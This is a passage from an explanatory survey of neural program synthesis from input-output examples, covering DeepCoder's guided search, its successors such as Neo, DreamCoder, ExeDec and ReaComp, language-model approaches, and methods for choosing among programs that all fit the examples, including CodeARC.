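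The main experiment was harder because the network trained on programs of up to four lines but the test programs had five, which made the program space thousands of times larger. The searches took so long that Balog and colleagues used only 100 test programs, after checking that a smaller sample would not have changed the earlier results much.

| Search | 20% of tasks | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
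| Depth-first | 163 → 24 s | 2,887 → 514 s | 6,832 → 2,654 s |
| Sort and add | 8,181 → 9 s | over 10,000 → 264 s | over 10,000 → 4,640 s |
| λ² | 463 → 48 s | not reported | not reported |

The network cuts sort and add's search time from 8,181 seconds to 9, a speedup of 907 times. But sort and add is a poor choice without the network, because a fixed ranking often puts a needed function far down the list and the search has to restart repeatedly. Plain depth-first search without the network takes only 163 seconds. The speedup from the best method without the network to the best method with it is 18 times for the easiest 20% of tasks, 11 times for 40%, and 2.6 times for 60%. On three-line programs, the corresponding speedups are about 32, 21 and 12.

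These are still large gains from a network that runs once and predicts only which functions occur. They shrink as the share of tasks to be solved rises, probably because the hardest tasks include those where the network ranked a needed function low. At 60% of the five-line tasks, depth-first search with the network overtakes sort and add. A bad ranking slows depth-first search too, but unlike sort and add, it doesn't repeat whole searches.

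*Automatic Program Synthesis of Long Programs with a Learned Garbage Collector*, the paper on PCCoder, a later system for the same language, repeats the main experiment with its own version of DeepCoder. This version took 67, 1,465 and 3,826 seconds to solve 20%, 40% and 60% of the tasks, while a search without a network took 484, 4,310 and 9,628 seconds. These times are longer than the original ones for depth-first search, which the paper attributes to the programming language used for the new version. The speedups of about 7, 3 and 2.5 times are broadly similar to the original depth-first speedups.

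Balog and colleagues offer another explanation for why sort and add gained more than depth-first search. The network predicts whether a function occurs anywhere in the program, which is what sort and add needs to choose its active set. Depth-first search would benefit more from a prediction of which function comes first. In the opening example, the network might correctly give high probabilities to all six functions, including REVERSE. Depth-first search might then start with REVERSE and have to try every program that begins with it before trying any other first line. Predicting functions by position might help, but Balog and colleagues did not test this.

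### A network that wrote the whole program

Balog and colleagues also trained a network to write the program itself, one symbol at a time. It read the examples with the same first part as the function-predicting network, then produced the code with a recurrent network. Since the most probable program was often wrong, they used *beam search*, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising partial programs and extends each one. They doubled that number until they found a program that fitted the examples or reached the 1,000-second limit.

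This method was competitive only on programs of one or two lines. On three-line programs, it took 292 seconds to solve 20% of the tasks, while sort and add with DeepCoder's predictions took 1.3 milliseconds.

The recurrent network had a much harder job because it had to choose the functions, their order and their arguments. An early mistake could push the right program out of the beam, whereas DeepCoder's network can make several mistakes and only delay the search. Generating candidates with a network is also much slower than enumerating them. Balog and colleagues found the recurrent network substantially harder to train than DeepCoder's network, which makes 34 separate predictions. They did not rule out that a better design or training method would succeed, and later models that write whole programs did far better.

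### Longer programs

The main experiment tests whether the network generalises to longer programs, since it never saw a five-line program in training. Balog and colleagues also trained separate networks on programs of each length from one to four lines, and tested each on programs of one to five lines. They excluded any test program that did the same thing as a shorter program in the experiment, so the longer tasks were new. They compared how long sort and add took to solve 20% of the tasks with and without each network, and concluded that the networks were useful beyond the lengths they had trained on.

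DeepCoder can handle programs longer than its training examples more easily than a network that writes code can. It outputs 34 probabilities whatever the program's length, so the network doesn't have to grow. Longer programs usually contain more functions, so a network trained on short programs will tend to make its probabilities too low. This needn't matter, because the search uses the probabilities only to rank the functions, as Fijalkow (2019) points out in *DeepCoder, Learning to write programs*. If the probabilities are all too low by a similar amount, the ranking stays the same. Balog and colleagues add that the search can make up for functions the network missed.

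The search itself is a much bigger obstacle. In a second experiment, the PCCoder researchers gave their version of DeepCoder 500 tasks at each of five lengths, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per task:

| Lines in the hidden program | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 5 | 63% |
| 8 | 11.2% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 12 | 4% |
| 14 | 2% |

Better predictions of the same kind would not fix this. Suppose a 14-line program uses only six functions and the network ranks them perfectly. By the C^T estimate, the final search still covers 6¹⁴ programs, or about 78 billion, and would take more than seven hours at 3 million programs a second. Real 14-line programs usually need more functions. Knowing which functions occur narrows the choice at each line, but the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of lines. PCCoder's network instead predicts the next line from the results so far, and it solved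 60% of the 14-line tasks.

### Learning from failed candidates

When a candidate program fails, DeepCoder's search discards it and tries the next one, without learning which other programs will fail for the same reason. *Program Synthesis using Conflict-Driven Learning* (Feng, Bastani and colleagues, 2017) introduced Neo, a system that does learn this from failed candidates.

Neo fills in a program piece by piece and uses facts about each function to check whether the unfinished program could still work. In one example from the Neo paper, the program must compute the total score of the best two teams in a league. The scores are [49, 62, 82, 54, 76], so the answer is 82 + 76 = 158. Suppose the unfinished program filters the list, takes some elements from the result and returns the first of them, but Neo hasn't yet filled in the filter condition or the number of elements to take. Neither filtering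 nor taking elements can raise the maximum, so the program can't return more than 82, let alone 158, however Neo fills in the rest.

A system with these rules could discard that unfinished program. Neo also identifies which facts caused the contradiction. The only relevant fact about taking elements was that it doesn't raise the maximum. Sorting, reversing and filtering don't raise it either, so using any of them instead would also fail. Neo applies the same reasoning to the other functions in the program and rules out 63 more unfinished programs without checking each one.

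Feng and colleagues tested Neo on 100 generated tasks in DeepCoder's language, all with at least five functions. DeepCoder's code was not public, so they wrote their own version based on its paper and emails from its developers. With a limit of five minutes per task, Neo solved 71% of the tasks in an average of 99 seconds, and their version of DeepCoder solved 32% in an average of 205 seconds. They also compared Neo with Morpheus, a tool specialised for reshaping tables of data in the programming language R. Neo solved 90% of those tasks and Morpheus solved 64%. DeepCoder was not tested on these tasks.

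The 32% figure is plausible, although comparisons in which researchers build their own version of a competitor call for caution. In Balog and colleagues' results, sort-and-add search solved 40% of five-line tasks in 264 seconds. Depth-first search solved 20% in 24 seconds but needed 514 seconds to reach 40%.

On these tasks, Neo uses the same kind of neural network as DeepCoder to decide what to try next, so the comparison measures what logical reasoning adds to the predictions. When Feng and colleagues removed the part of Neo that learns from contradictions, it solved 56% of the list tasks. So about 15 of the 39 percentage points between Neo and DeepCoder came from this learning. The other 24 presumably came mostly from using deduction to discard unfinished programs, although other differences between the two systems may have contributed.

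Neo requires someone to write down facts about every function. The facts can be incomplete, because Neo can still check a finished program by running it. But they must be true, or Neo may discard the correct program. Writing them is manageable for a language with 34 functions, but would be much harder for a general programming language with thousands of libraries.

### Better ways to use the probabilities

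Sort and add uses the predicted probabilities only to rank functions, ignoring how far apart they are, and it treats all functions in the active set alike. Suppose a model gives four instructions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 on each line, with the rest divided among others. A program that uses the third instruction four times has probability 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. One that uses the first instruction three times and the fourth once has probability 0.5³ × 0.05 = 0.00625, more than 60 times higher. Sort and add still tries the less probable program first, because the other one needs an instruction that isn't active yet.

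Fijalkow and colleagues asked which search would need the fewest attempts on average. If the hidden program is a random draw from the model's probabilities, the best search tries every program exactly once, from most to least probable. Sort and add repeats programs and tries them out of order. Fijalkow and colleagues' method, Heap Search, achieves the ideal order. It needs a model that gives a probability to each whole program, so DeepCoder's 34 separate numbers are not enough by themselves.

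Heap Search solved 97 of 137 list-processing tasks taken from DreamCoder, another synthesis system, with a limit of 100 seconds. An earlier method called A* tries the same programs in the same order, but it solved only 85 because it was slower. A* runs each new program from scratch, while Heap Search builds large programs out of smaller ones and reuses their results. Heap Search generated about 39,000 programs a second, compared with about 6,000 for A*.

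Even a search in perfect order of probability ignores how long its different parts take. Ellis, Ritchie and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning to Infer Graphics Programs from Hand-Drawn Images*, studied this with programs that reproduce diagrams using loops and reflections. They ran 24 restricted versions of the search in parallel, such as one that looked only for short programs without loops. They trained a model to divide the computing time among these versions, and it learned to favour those that were likely to contain a good program and quick to finish.

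On 100 drawings, Sketch alone took a median of 274 seconds and hit the one-hour time limit on 27%. A DeepCoder-style model that predicted which components the program would use, combined with sort and add, reduced the median to 187 seconds and the failures to 2%. Ellis and colleagues' own method also failed on 2%, but its median was only 28 seconds. A network that wrote the whole program failed on 94%. DeepCoder's approach therefore also helped with a very different kind of program, mainly by preventing the slowest searches from running out of time. The comparison used a simple model with hand-chosen features instead of a deep network because there were only 100 drawings to learn from.

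Researchers are still improving the search. Methods that try programs in exact order of probability have to keep track of many candidates for the next program, and they slow down as the candidates accumulate. Matricon, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2024), in *Eco Search*, describe the first such method for this kind of model whose time per program doesn't grow as the search goes on. Like Heap Search, it builds programs from smaller pieces and discards any piece that gives the same results on the examples as an earlier one. In the opening example, multiplying by 4 and then keeping the negative numbers gives the same list as doing the two steps in the other order, so the search builds on only one of them. While checking their proofs by computer, the researchers also found and corrected an error in the published instructions for Heap Search that made them wrong for some languages. Eco Search is still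 guided by a neural network trained on generated programs, and it solved 12% to 70% more tasks than its predecessors on tasks in DeepCoder's language and FlashFill-style text tasks.

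## Having the model write the program itself

A neural network can write the whole program itself, instead of guiding a search as it does in DeepCoder. Balog and colleagues tried this but had little success beyond very short programs. Later researchers got it to work, and today's coding models write programs this way.

Search works best in a small language. A search that tries every program up to a certain length will find one that fits the examples if one exists, and if it finds nothing, the user knows that no program up to that length fits. New tasks also don't have to resemble the ones the network was trained on, since poor predictions only slow the search down.

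These advantages disappear in a language like Python, which has far too many programs to try. A model that writes programs can write a plausible one directly, even in a large language. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) adds that neural methods generally cope better with mistakes in the examples, but that purely neural ones don't guarantee correctness. The system can still run each program on the examples and reject the ones that fail, but it can't guarantee that the model will ever write one that passes. That depends heavily on how much the task resembles the model's training tasks.

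### Writing text-editing programs token by token

In *RobustFill*, Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017) trained a network to write programs for spreadsheet tasks like those FlashFill handles. Given the examples January → jan, February → feb and March → mar, the network should write a program that takes the first three characters and converts them to lower case.

The network reads the examples character by character and writes the program one token at a time. A token is a small unit of code, such as a function name or a position in the text. To choose each token, it uses attention, which gives more weight to the most relevant characters. It processes each example separately but combines the results before every choice, so all the examples influence every token. Devlin and colleagues trained the network for about a day on 256 million random programs with generated examples.

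RobustFill still searches, but among programs the network proposes. The network's best guess fitted the examples only about half the time, so the system keeps up to 1,000 candidates, runs them all, and returns the most probable one that fits. A refined version also runs unfinished programs. If the output should be "jan" and a candidate has so far produced "Ja", adding more code can't fix it, so the system drops it. This raised the share of real tasks solved from 86% to 92%, counting a task as solved only if the program also worked on six rows the network had not seen.

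Devlin and colleagues also trained a similar network to produce the output text directly, without a program. It solved 53% of the tasks, while a comparable program-writing network solved 81%. The direct network had no program to test, so the system could not reject its bad guesses.

Excel's FlashFill also solved 92% of the tasks, although its developers had used the same tasks while building it. When Devlin and colleagues added typos to the examples, FlashFill's score dropped to 6% and RobustFill's only to 80%. FlashFill needs a program that matches the examples exactly, and no sensible program turns "john Smith" into "Smith, Jhn". RobustFill had been trained on examples with typos, and for this test it returned the program whose outputs came closest to the examples. This tolerance makes the examples a weaker check, because a program that disagrees with one may be ignoring a typo or may be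 wrong.

### A language that grows with experience

Another way to make long programs easier to find is to add functions to the language until the programs become short. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system that does this for itself. It repeats a cycle of three phases:

1. **Wake.** The system tries to solve a set of tasks by going through programs in order of probability, as estimated by a neural network. It keeps up to five of the best solutions for each task.
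2. **Abstraction.** It looks for pieces of code that its solutions have in common and turns them into new functions. A new function has to pay for itself by making the function library and the solutions shorter in total. For example, a ten-symbol fragment that appears in five programs takes up 50 symbols, but defining it once and calling it five times might take 15.
3. **Dreaming.** It trains the neural network on the tasks it has solved and on made-up ones. To make these up, it draws random programs from the enlarged library and runs them.

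Shared code is often hard to spot because two programs can do the same thing in different ways. DreamCoder therefore also considers rewritten versions of each solution. In one case there were about 10¹⁴ versions, which would have taken centuries to list. DreamCoder instead took only minutes to compute a compact form in which the versions share their common parts. From these versions it discovered MAP, which DeepCoder's designers had supplied by hand.

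DreamCoder worked through 109 list-processing tasks and built a library of about 20 functions. One of them finds the nth largest number in a list, using simpler functions learned earlier, such as one that finds the maximum. DreamCoder's program for sorting a list takes the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. This program has five function calls, and the search found it in under ten minutes. In the language DreamCoder started with, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

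As with DeepCoder, the number of combinations to search grows exponentially with the length of the program. With ten likely choices at each call, a program of 32 calls has 10³² possible combinations. If 20 new functions raise the choices to 30 but shorten the program to five calls, there are only about 24 million. DreamCoder still uses a guided search like DeepCoder's, but its language takes less work to design. However, it needs a varied set of tasks, including some easy enough to solve with its initial functions.

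### Predicting the next intermediate result

Writing a program in one go is harder in DeepCoder's language than in RobustFill's. RobustFill's programs mostly join separate pieces of text, so each piece of the program produces a visible part of the output. In DeepCoder's language, each line transforms earlier results, and the output may show little trace of the first lines. An example from Zenkner and colleagues turns [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4]:

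| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Subtract 2 from every number | [7, -1, 2, -2, -1] |
| Keep the positive numbers | [7, 2] |
| Double every number | [14, 4] |

(DeepCoder's own language can only subtract 1 at a time, but the extended version, Lambdabeam, can subtract 2.)

*ExeDec* (Shi, Hong and colleagues, 2023) splits the job between two networks. A *subgoal model* predicts the result of the next step, here [7, -1, 2, -2, -1]. A *synthesizer model* then writes one line of code to get from the input to that list. The system runs the line, adds the actual result to the available values, and predicts the next subgoal. It continues until a result matches the required output, exploring ten partial programs at once. Shi and colleagues compare this to a programmer thinking about what the next block of code should produce before writing it.

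The ExeDec paper tested its method on programs that differed from the training programs in five ways. Some were longer. Others combined kinds of function that had appeared only separately in training, or used them in a new order. The rest used a function that training had shown only by itself, or a variant of a function that training had left out. On DeepCoder's tasks, ExeDec's average success rate was 18 percentage points higher than that of a network writing the whole program, or 4.4 times as high, which implies rates of roughly 23% and 5%.

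Most of this gain came from writing one line at a time and running it. A version that did this without predicting subgoals was only 5 points behind ExeDec and slightly better on longer programs. *Shedding Light on Task Decomposition in Program Synthesis* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and Bartelt, 2025) removed ExeDec's subgoal model and gave its synthesizer the final output as the target at every step. This did almost as well as ExeDec overall, except on longer programs.

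They also found that the synthesizer can often recover from a bad subgoal. One task turns [42, -48] into [42, 42] by taking the running maximum, which needs only one line. The subgoal model wrongly predicted [-48, 42], so the synthesizer sorted the list. The next subgoal was wrong too, but the synthesizer still wrote a line that gave [42, 42].

### Why closer imitation gave worse programs

ExeDec's subgoal model is trained to predict the intermediate results of the training programs. In August 2026, Zenkner and colleagues showed that training it this way is not the best way to help the synthesizer.

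In their example, the subgoal model might predict [7, 0, 2, 3, -1] instead of [7, -1, 2, -2, -1]. Three of the five numbers are right, so imitation training treats this as a small error. But the synthesizer can't produce that list from [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] with any function in the language, because the input contains two 1s and MAP would have to turn one into 0 and the other into -1.

Other errors do no harm. The system never checks whether a step's result matches the subgoal, so the subgoal is only a hint. If the prediction were [7, -1, 2, -2, -2], the synthesizer might still write "subtract 2", and running that line would give the right list.

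Zenkner and colleagues therefore train the synthesizer first and then hold it fixed while they train the subgoal model. At each training step, they draw a random subgoal from the model's predictions and also take its most probable one. They give each to the synthesizer and compare the probabilities it assigns to the correct line of code. Training makes the random subgoal more likely if it led to the higher probability and less likely if it led to the lower one. They also train the subgoal model by ordinary imitation, because without it the subgoals became meaningless and the system solved fewer than 20% of the test tasks.

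The table compares the two ways of training the subgoal model on DeepCoder's tasks, using the same synthesizer.

| | Imitation only | With feedback from the synthesizer |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoals identical to the reference | 79.2% | 31.7% |
| Lines of code identical to the reference | 73.0% | 87.2% |
| Tasks solved | 66.5% | 73.6% |
| Tasks solved, longer programs than in training | 33.3% | 40.7% |

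Zenkner and colleagues conclude that a good subgoal depends on the synthesizer as well as the task. The reference subgoals still work well with the same synthesizer, which solved 94.7% of the tasks, and 79.8% of those with longer programs, when the researchers supplied them directly at test time. This suggests that the main problem is the imitating model's mistakes. The model trained with feedback departs from the reference more often, but in ways the synthesizer can handle. It also solved about 63 of 2,000 tasks that the synthesizer failed with the reference subgoals, nearly always by finding a different program.

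Part of the advantage may come from the choice of synthesizer. In this experiment, the synthesizer learned to write each line from the final output and received subgoals only at test time. The original ExeDec, whose synthesizer was trained on reference subgoals, performed between the two methods on ordinary DeepCoder tasks. Its difference from the new method was not statistically significant on those tasks, but the new method was clearly better on longer programs.

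A control experiment supports the explanation. In RobustFill's language, each step must produce the next part of the output, which leaves little choice of subgoals. Models trained with either method solved 94.1% of the tasks in this language.

### Language models and their training tasks

Large language models could draw on a much broader knowledge of code, but at first they were bad at working from examples alone. In 2023, Shi and colleagues gave Google's PaLM 2 a description of DeepCoder's language, four solved tasks, and a new task needing at most three lines. The model solved 25 of 200 tasks when it wrote the program in one attempt, and 46 when it predicted each intermediate result before writing the next line. When the new tasks combined functions differently from the solved ones, these scores fell to averages of about 3 and 8. Zenkner and colleagues found a similar weakness in Llama-3.1-8B,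 a small model from 2024. It solved 5 of 200 tasks as released, and 69 after they trained it on DeepCoder's tasks with feedback from the synthesizer.

Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, showed that the right training could make language models better than most specialised systems. Such training needs many programs with matching examples, and no large collection existed, so they built one from a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, such as 50 for lists and 40 for text editing. They showed some of these to a language model, asked it to write similar programs and inputs, and ran the programs to get the outputs. DeepCoder's outputs were also produced this way, but the new programs imitated solutions to tasks that people had chosen. Finally, they trained DeepSeekCoder, an open model already trained on ordinary source code, to write the program from the examples.

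The trained model almost never wrote a correct program on its first attempt. The system sampled tens or hundreds of programs, ran them all, and discarded any that contradicted the examples. This usually took a few minutes on one graphics processor. Wrong guesses do little harm in such a system, so Li and Ellis suggest that a language model's tendency to make things up may even help, because it produces a wide range of candidates.

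The best model solved 82% of a difficult set of text-editing tasks, compared with 33% for FlashFill. It also solved 90% of tasks that involved writing a program to draw a given picture, more than DreamCoder did. Because it wrote Python, it could do tasks that are hard to express in FlashFill's language, such as numbering every line of a poem. Another was changing state abbreviations to full names, such as NY to New York and CA to California, which the model did by writing out a table of the states from memory.

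Program length was a poor predictor of which tasks the model could solve. The probability the model assigned to the solution after reading the examples was a better predictor than the probability it assigned without them. This means the model was using the examples and not just writing common programs until one happened to fit.

Its performance still depended on the training tasks. A model with 7 billion weights solved 76% of the difficult text-editing tasks when the starting tasks came from the same collection, but only 59% when they came from an easier one. Li and Ellis then let the model try a separate set of the difficult tasks without giving it any solutions. They added the programs it found to the starting tasks, generated new training data, and trained it again, a process close to DreamCoder's cycle of waking and dreaming. This raised the number of text and list tasks solved by about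 16%, which would bring 59% up to about 68%.

The method helped even more with drawing programs longer than those in training, roughly tripling the number solved. But it worked by extending what the model could already do, so drawings unlike any it could solve at the start remained unsolved, even though a model trained on similar drawings could solve them.

In *The Kolmogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap between generated and real data. Their models had to write the shortest possible program that outputs a given sequence of numbers. After training on a million generated programs, a model with 1.5 billion weights did much better on generated sequences than the best general models of the time, but it struggled with real sequences from sound recordings, text and human DNA. More training data of the same kind helped only a little. This test is harder than Li and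 Ellis's because a generated sequence always has a program that produces it, while a stretch of DNA may have no program much shorter than the sequence itself.

### Searching in a language that the network invents

All these systems write programs in a language that people can read or an earlier search can process. In April 2026, *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* presented a network that learns its own language and searches for programs in it by gradient descent, which had often failed in the TerpreT experiments.

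The system, called the Neural Language Interpreter, has two parts. An encoder reads the examples and writes a program as a sequence of tokens, which have no meaning at the start of training. An interpreter network then applies the tokens to an input one at a time. During training, the encoder reads all but one of a task's examples, and the interpreter must produce the output of the remaining one. A penalty for using many different tokens encourages the system to build programs from a few reusable ones.

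Like the differentiable interpreters in the TerpreT experiments, the system can run programs that have a probability-weighted mixture of tokens at each position instead of a single token. At test time, it starts from the encoder's guess and several random variations of that guess. It adjusts each by gradient descent to reproduce the examples better, while gradually pushing the mixtures towards single tokens.

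In one experiment, a system was trained to shift a sequence left by one to five places. It learned to use token 231 for a shift of one place and token 476 for a shift of two. For a shift of eight places, it used 231 four times and 476 twice.

The table shows accuracy on tasks unlike those in training. The last column gives the best result from the other neural methods in the comparison.

| Training → test | Encoder's guess | With gradient search | Best other method |
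|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts of 1–5 places → 6–10 places | 0% | 99% | 3% |
| Shifts of 7–9 places → 1–3 places | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Single operations → combinations | 17% | 91% | 29% |

The search clearly accounts for the difference in results here. But these tasks are easy for an ordinary search in a language that already has a function for shifting by one place. The network's achievement was learning such a language from examples alone. On DeepCoder's tasks, for which good languages already exist, the new system's results were comparable to ExeDec's, although only ExeDec was trained using the correct programs.

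The invented language has no branches, and its functions can't take a number as a setting, so adding 3 and adding 4 need different tokens or combinations of tokens. The finished program may still contain mixtures of tokens, and only the interpreter network can run it. A user can't read or edit it like ordinary code.

### Having a language model write the search

A language model can also write a search program once, which then solves the individual tasks. *ReaComp* (Naik, Mathur and colleagues, May 2026) did this for a set of text puzzles. Each puzzle gives pairs of words, and the solution is an ordered list of replacements, such as "change every *ab* to *c*", that turns the first word of every pair into the second. The harder version needs up to 20 replacements, and their order matters because each one can create or destroy text that a later one applies to.

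Naik and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, attempt about 100 puzzles and recorded its reasoning, including its failures. They gave these records to a coding agent, a model that can also run and revise its code. The agent had to work out which strategies succeeded and turn them into an ordinary Python program that solves such puzzles. The finished solver doesn't use a language model, but the system can fall back on one if the solver fails on a new puzzle.

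The table gives the results on 1,216 tasks from the harder version. The costs include building the solvers.

| Method | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, up to 32 attempts per task | 68.4% | $57.83 |
| Coding agent (Qwen3.6) working on each task separately | 24.9% | about $224 |
| One solver written by the same agent | 74.7% | $0.85 |
| Seven solvers together | 84.7% | $7.11 |
| Seven solvers, then gpt-oss-120b if they fail | 85.8% | $19.89 |

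The same agent did far better by writing one solver than by tackling the tasks one at a time. The solvers' advantage comes from tasks that need long programs. On an easier set, where tasks need at most five replacements, gpt-oss-120b solved 93.8% with repeated attempts, and the seven solvers solved 91.3%. But the solvers took less than five minutes for the whole set, while the language model took about two days.

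Building a good solver involves some luck. The 74.7% solver was the best of three that the agent wrote from the same records, and the worst solved 51.8%. A solver that the agent wrote without seeing the recorded reasoning solved only 24.8%, so the reasoning probably helps, even allowing for this variation.

Naik and colleagues also tested the method on logic puzzles that ask for a rule to classify trains. A solver written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 46.8% of the hardest quarter of the puzzles, about the same as OpenAI's o3 (45%) and GPT-5 (46%). Adding gpt-oss-120b as a fallback raised the solver's score to 58%. Since o3 and GPT-5 date from 2025, their scores are a poor guide to what current frontier models can do.

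ReaComp gets much of the speed of searching a small language without needing a person to design the search. It is still limited to tasks with a small language and a quick, exact test. In these experiments, a program passed the test if it reproduced the given examples, and the solvers sometimes passed with clumsy programs. When Naik and colleagues used them to find the sound changes that turned words of an ancestral language into words of its descendants, individual solvers typically got about 70% right, but only about 30% when the rules had to be compact. The solvers often wrote rules that fixed individual words instead of finding the general sound changes that linguists look for.

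## Choosing among programs that all fit the examples

Suppose a user gives one example, the input [1, 2, 3] with the output [3, 2, 1]. In DeepCoder's language, REVERSE fits this example, and so does SORT followed by REVERSE. A stranger program also fits. It multiplies every number by −1 and then adds 1 four times, which subtracts each number from 4. The input [2, 1, 3] separates the three programs, because REVERSE gives [3, 1, 2], SORT followed by REVERSE gives [3, 2, 1], and subtracting from 4 gives [2, 3, 1].

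DeepCoder stops at the first program that fits the examples, so the order of the search determines which one the user gets. If the network ranks SORT above REVERSE, depth-first search tries every program that begins with SORT before any that begins with REVERSE, so it returns the two-line program. Balog and colleagues mention the problem of ranking the programs that fit, but they worked only on the search. They measured how long each search took to find any program that fit the five examples, so their results don't show how often that program would have given the right output for a sixth.

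### Preferring short or typical programs

A common rule is to return the shortest program that fits. Long programs far outnumber short ones, so more of them fit by accident. DeepCoder's language has only about a thousand two-line programs, so if one of them fits five varied examples, it probably isn't by accident. But there are ten billion five-line programs, and a few of those are likely to fit by accident.

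However, a program's length depends on which functions the designers included. DeepCoder's language can reverse a list in one line but needs two to sort it in descending order. The rule therefore picks REVERSE in the opening example, even if most people who type such an example want a descending sort. Ties are also fairly common, as Clymo and colleagues found with generated examples.

*Neural-Guided Deductive Search for Real-Time Program Synthesis from Examples* (2018) describes two text-editing programs that fit the same example, but given the name "Yoshua Bengio", one returns "Y Bengio" and the other returns "s Bengio". In a four-letter first name, the fourth letter from the end is the initial, so a rule that counts from the end can fit an example with such a name and still pick the s in "Yoshua". A person who knows how names are abbreviated can see which program is better, but a computer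 needs to get that knowledge from something other than the example.

One way to choose is to learn a ranking from solved tasks. In *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, Singh and Gulwani (2015) trained FlashFill's ranking on tasks for which they knew the right program. Training adjusts a scoring function until the right program scores higher than the others that fit the same examples. FlashFill often finds too many fitting programs to list, so it stores them compactly as combinations of shared parts, and the ranking has to work with those parts. On about 175 tasks from the Excel team and help forums, the learned ranking reduced the average number of examples needed from 4.17 to 1.48. One example was enough for 74% of the tasks, which mattered because Microsoft would not ship FlashFill until it could learn common tasks from one example.

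A learned ranking favours what people usually want, so someone with an unusual request may still have to give more examples. Language models also favour some programs over others, and this can make them choose the wrong one. In *PBE Meets LLM*, Zhang and Park (2025) asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to write programs that rearrange tables. One task was to collect the last entry of every row into a single row. In the example table, the second column happened to contain 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the model's program used those numbers as positions in the output. The program worked on the example but crashed on the test table, where the numbers were 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9.

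Li and Ellis measured how often their system generates a correct program but returns a wrong one. When several of the programs it samples fit the examples, it returns one of them at random. On the difficult text-editing tasks, it generated a correct program for 88% but returned a correct one for only 82%. Better ranking could have raised the second figure by at most six percentage points, because the model never wrote a correct program for the other 12%. FlashFill++, a successor to FlashFill, generates a correct program for nearly 100% of the tasks, but its developers reported only that figure, which doesn't show how often a user would get the correct program.

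### Using the inputs that still need answers

A spreadsheet user who wants to convert 500 rows may type the first output or two and leave the rest to the software. The system can run its candidate programs on the remaining inputs and find where their outputs differ. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (Lee, Koo and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to discard candidates.

In one of their tasks, "Conger, Minnesota(MN)" should become "State: Minnesota". A program that takes only the first word after the comma, without the bracket, fits this example. On the row "Princeton, New Jersey(NJ)", it returns "State: New", while a program that takes everything up to the bracket returns "State: New Jersey". A language model can recognise the second output as more plausible because it has information about American states. The method works as follows:

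1. A language model writes a set of programs, 32 in the main text-editing and Python experiments, and the system keeps those that fit the example.
2. The system runs them on all the remaining inputs and puts programs with identical outputs into one group.
3. It selects an input on which the groups disagree, and a second language model chooses the most plausible of the possible outputs.
4. The system discards every group that gave a different output, and repeats the last two steps until only one group is left.

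The system selects the input whose answer will rule out the most groups in the worst case. Suppose there are eight groups. On one input, four groups give one answer, three give another, and the last gives a third answer. On a second input, seven groups agree and one differs. The first input leaves at most four groups, but the second could leave seven, so the system uses the first.

The table shows how often all the outputs for a task were correct when GPT-4.1 was the second model. It covers only tasks that had both right and wrong programs.

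| Tasks | Random program that fits | GPT-4.1 predicts every output | Test-time transduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text editing | 66.6% | 85.7% | 93.3% |
| Python functions | 70.6% | 59.7% | 85.9% |
| Puzzles with rows of numbers | 24.0% | 41.9% | 71.8% |

Combining programs with predictions worked better than using either alone. It also took fewer calls to GPT-4.1 than having the model predict every output (164 instead of 1,490 on the Python tasks). The gains are smaller on the full sets of tasks, where sometimes no candidate is correct. There, transduction raised the score from 72.7% to 82.5% on text editing, from 64.8% to 72.4% on Python functions, and from 23.9% to 37.8% on the puzzles.

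The method also needs a good second model, because one wrong choice can permanently discard the correct program. When the weaker GPT-4o mini made the choices, accuracy on the Python tasks was 73.2%, barely better than picking a fitting program at random.

Agreement between programs is also useful evidence that they are correct. On the text-editing tasks, a randomly chosen program was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for a randomly chosen group. The correct group therefore tends to contain more programs than the wrong ones, presumably because different attempts go wrong in different ways. A system that can't ask for help could return a program from the largest group.

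### CodeARC: ten examples are often too few

Lee and colleagues' method needs a language model that can recognise a plausible output. For many functions, that requires knowing what the function is for, so the system has to get the output from someone who knows, or by running a program that already does the job. *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around the second option. It contains 1,114 hidden Python functions, averaging nine or ten lines, taken from programming exercises and competition-style problems.

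The model gets ten input-output examples of a hidden function, with no description, and must write a function that behaves the same way. It can run the hidden function on inputs of its choice until it has seen 30 input-output pairs, including the first ten. It can also submit a program to a testing oracle twice. The oracle uses *differential testing*, which means running two programs on many inputs to try to find one where their outputs differ. If the oracle finds such an input, the model receives it as a counterexample.

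Differential testing is stricter than a fixed set of tests because the testing tool chooses inputs to expose faults in the particular program being tested. It still can't prove that two programs always agree, and no method can decide this for every pair of programs. It also needs code that feeds suitable inputs to both programs, which language models can usually write. In *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026), which applies the technique to model-written programs, the small model GPT-4.1 nano produced working versions of such code for an average of 94.5% of tasks.

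Wei and colleagues checked the first program that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote for each task. The program fitted all ten examples in 67.6% of tasks but passed the oracle in only 38.9%, so 42% of the programs that fitted the examples were wrong on some other input.

Some of these errors wouldn't bother a user. In one task, the hidden function checks whether all the elements of a list are different by putting them into a set. Python sets can't contain lists, so the function crashes if the elements are themselves lists. The model's first program compared the elements in pairs and handled such inputs. The oracle rejected it because it didn't crash, and the model then switched to a set. The difference matters to someone who needs to copy an old program exactly, as in reverse engineering, but someone who just wanted to find duplicates would probably prefer the rejected version.

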